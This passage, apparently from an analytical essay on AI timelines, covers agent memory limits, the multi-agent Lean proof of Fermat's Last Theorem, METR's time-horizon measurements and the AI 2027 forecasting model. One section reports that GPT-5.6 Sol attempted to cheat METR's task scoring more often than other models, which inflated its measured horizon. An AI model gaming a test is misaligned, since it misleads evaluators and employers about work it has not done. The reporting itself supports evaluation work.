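To repair the second day's date format on the eighth day, an agent needs to be able to find out what it did on the second. A model works from its context window, which is the text it can take in at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's window held a million tokens, about ten copies of the first Harry Potter book. At the rate Ord assumed for o3, the museum's migration would take about 53 million tokens, enough to fill that window more than 50 times.

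Scaffolds commonly deal with a full context window in two ways. The scaffold can ask the model to summarise its work so far, then clear the window and have the model continue from the summary. This lets the agent keep working, but every summary leaves something out. If each one had a 95% chance of preserving the fact that merging on email addresses had failed, the fact would have only a 7% chance of surviving 52 summaries. The scaffold can also let the agent keep notes in files and search them later. Repeated summarising doesn't alter the notes, but the agent has to recognise what is worth writing down and think to look for it a week later.

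Neither method makes the agent better at its job the way experience improves an employee. That would take continual learning, which by some definitions requires the model's weights to change. Epoch AI uses a broader definition that includes whatever a model learns from the text in its context window, and has argued that windows thousands of times longer might be enough. An agent could then keep its whole history at a company in that window, including its mistakes and how it corrected them.

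Epoch's estimate of the context length required starts with a recording of the agent's screen. At two images a second and 250 tokens an image, the recording uses 500 tokens a second. A million-token window holds 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. Ten million tokens hold between five and six hours, and 10 billion hold about eight months. Eight months of continuous recording is equivalent to more than two and a half years of 40-hour work weeks.

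A record in words would be much smaller. Epoch supposed that someone reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech:

$$125\ \text{words a minute}\times 360\ \text{minutes}=45{,}000\ \text{words}\approx 60{,}000\ \text{tokens}$$

Rounded up, that is 100,000 tokens a day, or about 36 million a year. The museum engineer's ten working days would come to a million tokens, which a context window from 2025 could hold. A screen recording of the same 80 hours would take 144 million. Epoch also reported that context windows had been growing thirtyfold a year. At that pace, they would grow from a million tokens to 10 billion in less than three years.

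The smaller estimate holds only if words can capture what people learn on the job, and much of that is tacit. An engineer may feel uneasy about a total without being able to explain why. Epoch accepts that written summaries lose such knowledge, but suggests that a model could spend idle hours reworking its notes into a more useful form, or store part of its internal state instead of text. It also concedes that companies would have to record far more of their work, which is the problem Ho had with his emails.

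A long window is also of little use if the model handles it badly. Epoch noted that models could become incoherent long before their windows were full, and that users often started a new chat because a model had fixated on its earlier mistakes. The experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest why this is hard to fix. The models that resisted their own errors seem to have done so by ignoring their past answers, but an agent needs to learn from its past. If a merge failed, for example, it has to read that, understand why, and avoid repeating the mistake. The running-sum task doesn't test this ability, because nothing in the record showed that the false answers were wrong.

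Long context windows are also expensive. According to Epoch, Google DeepMind decided against releasing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because of the cost. Long runs may also slow research. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, has said that experiments become much harder to iterate on when a model takes hours to respond, and he called this perhaps the best argument for long timelines. If an improvement to an agent's memory shows up only after the agent has worked for a month, researchers can test about 12 successive generations a year, even if they run many versions in parallel.

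### Single agents on long tasks

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in February 2025, tests whether an agent can run a simulated vending-machine business on its own. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays its costs, and its score is the money it makes. None of these decisions is difficult, but Epoch AI reported that models sometimes "derail" and lose large sums well before their context windows are full, so running out of context can't be the whole explanation. Feedback is also slow and ambiguous, since a bad order may not show up in the accounts until much later. The failures are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026 because the models tested were from 2025.

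MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests agents on long programming tasks. An agent receives a program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. Without guidance, it has to write a new program that behaves the same way, and tests compare the two programs' outputs. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit, a task that the benchmark's creators guessed would take an engineer weeks. The agent had to keep a large design consistent as it grew, which is part of what long projects require. But it could check any piece of its program at any time by running the original, and the museum's engineer has no such reference.

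### Teams of agents that worked for days

Much larger projects have succeeded in mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and the task was to rewrite the argument in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the run lasted from 7 to 17 August. Dozens of agents worked at once and wrote 13 million lines.

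Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had begun a community effort in 2024 to do the same thing and expected it to take years. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks people can learn nothing new about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

The agents had very little human direction. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, occasionally told them which part of the proof to prioritize. But they did have a plan, since they followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument.

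Several early attempts started well but failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues had built at Columbia University. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind it, the platform keeps a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Each statement lists the others it depends on, so an agent that has just started or lost its context can see what has been proved and what to attempt next. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for earlier results and reuse them.

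Prove2Me split an 11-day project into many shorter ones. The agents produced about six billion tokens and proved about 30,300 theorems, or roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem, including failed attempts. That average would fill a fifth of a million-token context window, though some theorems must have taken far more, and what agents read also takes up space. Because the tree stored the rest of the project, an agent on average had to keep track of little more than the theorem it was working on.

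Lean did the other half of the work by stopping errors from spreading. The final proof used 29,500 of the theorems. If each had been right with probability 99.9% and nobody had checked them, the chance that all were right would have been

$$0.999^{29{,}500}\approx 1.5\times10^{-13}$$

With a checker, even an agent that fails half the time can build the whole chain, because it can try again whenever a proof fails. The formula for compounding error doesn't apply to work like this. But Lean also accepts valid proofs of useless theorems, so the agents could still have spent days on a dead end. The published proof, the tree and Peng's instructions all made that less likely.

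A smaller project used the same method. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together only through Prove2Me and finished in three days, so the method doesn't require a laboratory's computing budget.

### Who or what keeps the work on course

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is strong evidence that AI systems can make steady progress for 11 days on work whose parts depend on one another, but much weaker evidence that a single agent can. Anthropic's agents went off course when they had to keep track of the project themselves, and finished it when a platform tracked it for them. This suggests that the platform provided something the agents lacked. The comparison wasn't controlled, though, since the later attempt also drew on the failed ones, which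 supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

It may not matter to an employer whether an agent remembers its work or relies on a scaffold to keep track of it. Companies already use task lists, meetings and written records because people forget things. If a scaffold can keep any project on course, agents can do long jobs without long memories, and people who predict short timelines need only expect better scaffolds. Their case then depends on how much remote work a scaffold can organise this way.

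Mathematics is unusually well suited to it. A theorem has an exact statement, a program can check the proof, and once proved it stays proved. The museum could do something similar for part of its migration. An agent could keep a list of decisions and everything that depends on each, so that if the date format changed, it could see at once which work to redo. Programs could look for duplicates and compare the total with the finance department's count. But someone has to decide what belongs on the list, and programs can fail to catch an early decision that was wrong. If nobody adds the question about lapsed life members, letters will go to the wrong people even though every check passes.

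## What the measured task-horizon trend shows

People on both sides of the dispute use METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project based its first forecasts on their growth, while Ho accepted the growth but doubted that it showed how soon agents would do work outside software. In March 2023 the best agent had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. By November 2026 it was about a working week, half the length of the museum's migration. The measurements have become less certain as the horizons have grown, because it is hard to find out how long people take to do long tasks and how often agents really complete them.

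### How METR gets its numbers

METR's first task set contained 170 tasks. METR researchers wrote 66 very short ones for it and took most of the rest from HCAST, METR's collection of longer tasks. A few came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Each task has written instructions, a computer environment and a program that scores the result. People generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents.

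According to METR, the people who do the tasks have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed the data in October 2026, report that about four people typically try each task. They say METR had to rely on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded.

An agent makes six independent attempts at each task, more than a thousand in total, within limits on time and tokens. Programs search the records for attempts that may have gamed the scoring, and several people review the flagged attempts. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens to finish. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

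Many of the tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Nine variants of one problem therefore count as much as three unrelated tasks. After fitting each agent's curve, METR plots the record-setting models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and draws a straight line through them. The slope gives the doubling time.

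Two models are enough to show the arithmetic. On the tasks METR has used since January 2026, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 986 days later, has one of 320 minutes. The doubling time between them is

$$\frac{986\ \text{days}}{\log_2(320/3.5)}\approx 151\ \text{days}$$

METR's own line for the period since 2023 also takes account of the models in between, and gives 131 days.

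### The first result

METR published its first trend in March 2025. The best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the record had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) acknowledged that agents still couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's. METR still thought task length was a useful measure, because agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but to fail at stringing many steps together.

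The early part of the trend depends on the 66 short tasks, because the models of 2019 could not do anything longer. METR's researchers therefore fitted a trend to the models of 2023 to 2025 without those tasks and projected it backwards, and it agreed with the trend since 2019. They also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software repairs. Those horizons also grew exponentially but doubled faster, which the researchers attributed to errors in the benchmark's estimates of how long the repairs take people.

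To see whether the trend might apply to ordinary jobs, the researchers rated their longer tasks on 16 features that tend to make real work messier than a test, such as mistakes that can't be undone and situations that change while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but had improved at a similar rate on both.

The similar rate somewhat supports short timelines, because it suggests that messiness delays agents' progress without stopping it. But no task had more than half of the 16 features, so the messiest work in the study was still fairly clean, and none of it resembled the museum's migration.

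### A revised task set

In January 2026, METR released a revised set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mainly because some instructions were confusing, some scoring programs had errors and some tasks were easy to game. That left 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also moved its tests to different software, which made little difference to the results.

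METR recalculated the task horizons of 14 models. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend line steeper, although the models themselves had not changed.

| Task set and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
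| Original, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Revised, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Original, since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Revised, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 95% confidence interval for the revised figure since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and the old interval was 129 to 211, so the two estimates are statistically compatible. But those intervals account for the variation expected from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and METR had kept most of the old ones. It concluded that difficulty is probably spread slightly differently among the new tasks, so they measure a slightly different trend. Anyone projecting these rates a few years ahead should allow for the choice of tasks as well as the starting date.

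A larger problem is that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. These long tasks determine the newest agents' horizons, because those agents pass most of the shorter ones. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

The next record shows why one model's horizon is hard to interpret alone. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40. Then Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had scored about five. Cotra described the surprise in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Taken literally, the two results imply a doubling every two months, but 12 hours was still within Opus 4.5's confidence interval. Because the two models attempted the same tasks, many of the errors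 affect both, so METR can rank them more confidently than it can estimate either horizon.

Epoch AI looked for a speedup on other measures and found one on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies can therefore easily train with RL. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools, but there were too few early results to rule one out. Epoch warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up.

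### When agents outgrew the tasks

A fitted curve can estimate an agent's 50% horizon well only if the agent fails often enough on the longest tasks. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) explained that most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

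A simplified example shows why. With the slope *β* = 1 used earlier, an agent's odds of success equal its horizon divided by the length of the task. Suppose all 31 long tasks took people 12 hours each. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would have odds of 16 to 12 and pass about 18 of them. An agent with a 32-hour horizon would pass about 23. Doubling the horizon would therefore mean passing only about five more tasks, and a few faulty tasks or bad time estimates could produce the same difference.

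In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected attempts to cheat more often than with any public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
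| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The usual rule may understate the model's ability, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or over 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

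For an employer, 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three figures, since a remote worker who fakes the result hasn't done the job. But the figure depends on more than the model, because METR thinks the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. Because METR was using the trend to check the measurement, the result could hardly count as new evidence for the trend.

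### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had added some tasks that they estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that were more open-ended.

Growth continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. It put the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the record reached the top of the range Cotra had thought likely more than a month before the end of the year.

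Faisal's report gives no interval for GPT-6 Astra. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about half to 2.3 times the estimate. An interval of the same proportions around a 40-hour estimate would run from 21 to 91 hours. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

METR had good reason to estimate these times, since measuring them would take so much expert work. If four people each spent 40 hours on a task, timing it would take 160 hours. Fifty such tasks would take 8,000 hours, or about four working years, and many of the attempts would fail. The errors in METR's estimates should mostly cancel if some are too high and others too low, but not if experts consistently overestimate or underestimate week-long projects.

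The new doubling time falls between METR's two earlier estimates from the revised task set, which were 89 days for growth since 2024 and 131 days for growth since 2023. The update therefore shows the fast growth of recent years continuing to longer tasks, but doesn't by itself show that growth is speeding up.

METR also included two tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs good enough to use. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

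Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is consistent with METR's decision not to use any of the designs, because a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running. Both sides of the dispute can find support in these results. Agents were much weaker at this judgment task than at long programming tasks, as Erdil and Ho would expect, but they improved noticeably within a year, as Kokotajlo and Lifland would expect.

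The rate of that improvement is unknown, because two kinds of task are too few to establish a trend and a rating such as "borderline above the bar" can't be converted into hours. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of predictions from benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' results.

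The results on the judgment tasks agree with other evidence. In earlier follow-up work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when a person assesses the whole result than when a program scores it. In the same week as the update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

### How much the statistical critiques change

METR's method treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI models. In place of log₂ *t* in METR's formula, they put a flexible curve *f*, the same for every model, that can bend but never fall:

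$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a-b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

If METR's assumption were right, *f* would be a straight line. The fitted *f* is close to straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and curves of this kind predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

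GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, so much of the growth in 2023 and 2024 took place in the flat stretch, where growth was easiest. The horizon then rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a little over 11 months later. Those 3.6 doublings, one every 3.2 months, were all above the flat stretch. The critique therefore weakens the case for rapid improvement before 2025 more than the case for rapid improvement since. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the finding that growth was exponential.

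In a reanalysis from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) notes that METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few people or a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

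METR also leaves out people's failed attempts when it averages how long a task takes. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer, so averaging only the successes makes a task look shorter than it is for a typical professional. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so leaving them out may have led METR to understate what agents can do.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Suppose that the true human times are all *c* times as long as METR's. Every agent's horizon is then also *c* times as long, and

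$$\log_2(c\,h)=\log_2 c+\log_2 h$$

so the whole trend line moves up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it changes the date at which agents reach any given horizon by a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger testers had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures. For example, a rise from 15 minutes to 8 hours is five doublings. If the 8-hour tasks really take most professionals 16 hours and the short ones are timed correctly, the rise is six doublings, and agents have improved faster than METR found. If experts overestimate how long the long tasks take, agents have improved more slowly. METR had already blamed this type of error for the different doubling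 time on SWE-bench. The new tasks are the most prone to it because they are the longest and METR has measured the fewest human times for them.

The 80% horizons are less certain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique from 2026, argues that they are about ten times too long, because METR's figures are for a task of typical difficulty for its length, and the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest raise it. That correction may be too large, since METR fits its curve to the results on easy and hard tasks together. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, or a year of progress at the current pace, which matches the critique's own estimate of the effect on forecasts.

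METR has suggested that horizons at still higher reliability should grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends look alike. This is weak evidence because, as METR (2026) notes, the two figures come from the same two-parameter curve and so are not fully independent. METR's March 2026 correction to its curves also lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

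A more general objection applies even if every human time is correct. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps as a thermometer does, so whether progress looks exponential depends on the chosen scale. Hours of human work are convenient for employers, who pay for hours, but going from one day to two need not be as large an improvement as going from one week to two. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a measured example of unequal steps. Unequal steps also limit what anyone can infer from the shape of the curve, including whether it will bend upwards.

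The main result holds despite these criticisms. Agents can now do much longer self-contained software tasks than before, and METR's estimates of the doubling time since 2023 all fall between about 3 and 5.5 months. The current length of the horizon is much less certain. An estimated horizon of one working week might really be as short as two days or longer than two weeks.

For the dispute about remote work, the current length of agents' task horizon matters less than which kinds of work share its growth rate. Suppose agents have a horizon of 40 hours on clean software tasks and 4 hours on messy work. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, messy work is only a year behind. If the horizon on messy work doubles once a year, agents will need more than three years to reach 40 hours on it, and the gap will keep widening. METR's 2025 comparison of messier and cleaner tasks favours the first possibility,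 but only for tasks that a program could score. Its newer judgment tasks are closer to the work in dispute, but they have not yet yielded a rate of improvement.

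## Whether the trend will grow faster than exponentially

If the best time horizon is now 40 hours, or one working week, and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the middle of 2028. If the doubling time shrinks, it will get there sooner, and on some forecasters' curves the time horizon becomes infinite before 2030. Forecasters who accept the same METR measurements can therefore give very different dates for this milestone.

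Growth is exponential when every doubling takes the same time, *D*. A horizon that starts at *H*₀ is then, after time *t*,

$$H(t)=H_0\,2^{t/D}$$

Going from 40 hours to 2,000 is a fiftyfold increase, or log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 20 months.

Superexponential growth is any growth in which the doublings get shorter. The AI Futures Project used a simple version, in which each doubling is shorter than the one before by a fixed fraction *r*. The first *n* doublings then take

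$$D+D(1-r)+\dots+D(1-r)^{n-1}=D\,\frac{1-(1-r)^n}{r}$$

If *r* is 0.1, the second doubling takes 3.2 months and the third 2.9, so the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after about 16 months instead of 20. As *n* grows, (1 − *r*)ⁿ approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of *D*/*r*, or 36 months.

| Months from now | Horizon if every doubling takes 3.6 months | Horizon if each doubling is 10% shorter |
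|---|---|---|
| 6 | 127 hours | 133 hours |
| 12 | 400 hours | 580 hours |
| 24 | 2 working years | 28 working years |
| 30 | 6 working years | 2,600 working years |
| 36 | 20 working years | infinite |

After a year, the exponential and faster-than-exponential curves differ by less than the likely error in METR's measurements. Two years after that, the faster curve has no limit on the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

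### Why the doublings might get shorter

The time horizon compares agents with people, so an agent can have an infinite 80% horizon without finishing an infinitely long task. It has to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length that people can do. Lifland expects that AI far better than people at everything would meet that standard. If it does so with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to rise from hours to infinity by the time that amount is reached, whereas an exponential curve is still finite at that point. METR calls this a good argument that growth will eventually become superexponential in its account of the measure's limitations.

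The argument says little about when. It might also fail, because METR requires a fixed success rate, and even a superhuman agent might succeed less often as tasks get longer, as METR's human testers did. Lifland answers with a thought experiment about a programmer sped up 100 times. On a task where a single attempt works only 2% of the time, the programmer can make 100 attempts in the time allowed, and at least one works with probability

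$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

This helps only if the programmer can tell which attempt worked. That is easy with a program that has to pass tests, but a museum could receive 100 versions of its membership database and not know which one was right.

Another way to allow for human failure is to drop the fixed success rate and find the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* found that this horizon had been doubling every 1.9 months and would reach human level in about 2026 or 2027. But the result depends heavily on how well people are assumed to do. By this method, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* put Claude's horizon at the figure in its title, which is about 840,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes.

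Second, Lifland argues that agency is a general skill. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which an agent has to acquire subject by subject, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take planning and error correction, which the agent uses again and again. The AI 2027 forecast estimated that going from a week to a year might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. Each step is between five and six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the estimate fits an *r* of 0.1.

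But it is only an estimate, and one can argue the opposite. The internet has many more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones, and an amateur can often complete a week-long programming project by following tutorials, while a year-long one takes experience. The only relevant measurement is the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, but it covers much shorter tasks, and the doublings after it were harder than those within it.

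In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Cotra gave a third reason, that longer tasks are easier to divide. Nobody can split an hour of debugging among several workers, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work can be split, though awkwardly. A month's work splits fairly well, and people nearly always divide a project lasting years into milestones and give the parts to different workers. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do tasks as long as the museum's migration, which takes 80 hours, could make progress on a project of any size, with some planning the work and the rest doing the parts.

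Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project into parts that can be done without understanding the whole might itself be a two-month task. Such a division worked for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody could have written exact instructions on the first morning for every part of the museum's job.

Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need. On METR's earlier tasks, which took up to about 20 hours, a team would have needed nearly as long as one person. On longer tasks, the gap between the two times grows. Suppose a 40-hour task still takes a team 40 hours, but a 2,000-hour project takes it only 200. If difficulty depends on team time, an agent with a 40-hour horizon is 2.3 doublings away from the project instead of 5.6. Steady progress in team time would then look superexponential on METR's chart,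 starting at about the task lengths agents have now reached.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Redwood Research's post questions the comparison with human teams because AIs are already extremely good at understanding a complicated situation from a reasonably clear written description. The way people divide work may therefore be a poor guide to what work agents can divide. The commenter also notes that team time would be harder to translate into practical effects.

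Finally, AI may speed up AI research. Each doubling would then take less calendar time than the last, even if all of them took the same amount of effective compute. The forecast in Lifland and colleagues' November update depends mainly on this effect.

### The AI 2027 timelines model and its critic

The model behind *AI 2027* predicted when a company would have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods started in spring 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It projected growth until the horizon reached the length each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need, then moved the date earlier to account for AI's help with research. The forecasters gave 45% of the weight to superexponential growth with *r* at 0.1, about the same to exponential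 growth, and 10% to slower growth.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal, examines the models' equations and code. The modelers replied in detail later that year, rejecting most of the criticism but acknowledging several errors.

The first objection was to the curve itself. It reaches infinity after *D*/*r*, or 45 months, wherever it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The authors answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard a doubling is depends on what agents can already do. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. With each of those earlier doublings longer than the next, the first would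 take

$$\frac{4.5\ \text{months}}{0.9^{36}}\approx 200\ \text{months}$$

and the horizon would become infinite after more than 160 years. That is a good answer to the nanosecond example. But the date of the infinity still depends entirely on *D* and *r*. The forecasters' 80% range for *D* ran from 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinity anywhere from 25 to 90 months away.

titotal also objected that *r* was exactly 10% in every superexponential run, with no reason given. Lifland later let it vary, and chose a median of 8% for the next model. To check that choice, Lifland estimated from personal experience of programming how hard successive doublings would be. The estimates suggested that doublings would become much easier only for tasks lasting weeks or months, so the formula speeds up too early. Lifland tried other formulas but found none that was as simple and fitted better.

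If companies now release models sooner after training them, progress has been slower than release dates suggest, because older models were finished longer before their release. The forecasters had instead taken the shorter delay as a sign of acceleration and used it to argue for superexponential growth. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The most consequential error was in how the model calculated AI's speedup of research. It multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and by about 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between, the code used the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87. titotal found the error by running the model backwards, which implied that AI research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution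 at 3% to 30%. Correcting this error alone made the median date nine months later.

As titotal pointed out, the graph in *AI 2027* didn't come from the model. The authors apologised for not making that clear, and later found another mistake in the code behind the graph. They also said that the model's central path was below the graph in 2025, so comparing new results with the graph had made the model look less accurate than it was.

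The second, more complicated method began by fitting a curve to scores on METR's research problems. titotal found that the simulation never used this curve and instead used a date each forecaster had chosen. The authors said the curve had informed their choices. They agreed that fitting it served little purpose and left this step out of the next model.

The critics titotal and Peter Johnson found problems in the model, and its authors found a few more. Fixing them all moved the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors said such corrections were normal in a young field and that a flawed model was better than intuition alone. They also concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

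That conclusion did not come from the data. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton had questioned, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, how much past measurements supported a superexponential trend. One of the model's authors mostly agreed, saying that they had included the curve for conceptual reasons and that the evidence did little to distinguish it from an exponential.

### Whether the data can show which curve is right

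In 2025, METR fitted three curves to data on models released since 2019. According to its page of measurements, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR did not use an S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. Without such a sign, tiny changes in the data can greatly shift the estimate of where growth will level off.

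Rejecting one hyperbola doesn't rule out every superexponential curve, though. titotal fitted two others to METR's 11 data points. One was the AI 2027 formula, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and an *r* of 8.4%. The other had a quadratic exponent. Both fitted equally well by eye, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

Moss repeated the exercise in 2026 with METR's newer tasks, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. The method came from educational testing, where researchers estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Moss tried four models of how the agents' ability rose over time, and all four fitted the data about equally well.

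| How ability rises | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The data barely changed Moss's initial assumption about that date, so they contained almost no information about it. The power law could have bent upward or downward, and the data favoured an upward bend. In the comments, a METR researcher objected that Moss had left out models from before 2023, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and still couldn't tell which curve fit best.

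Exponential and faster-than-exponential curves differ most at long horizons, which METR could hardly measure. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Earlier data doesn't help much either. Growth sped up around 2024, but forecasters can read that as the start of a continuing acceleration or as a single step from one exponential to a faster one.

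### How earlier extrapolations have done

Cotra's January 2026 forecast started from the roughly five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. METR published its next major update almost exactly a year after that release, so we can compare several extrapolations with the result. The first three rates below come from Cotra's footnotes.

| Rate of growth from 5 hours | 50% horizon a year later |
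|---|---|
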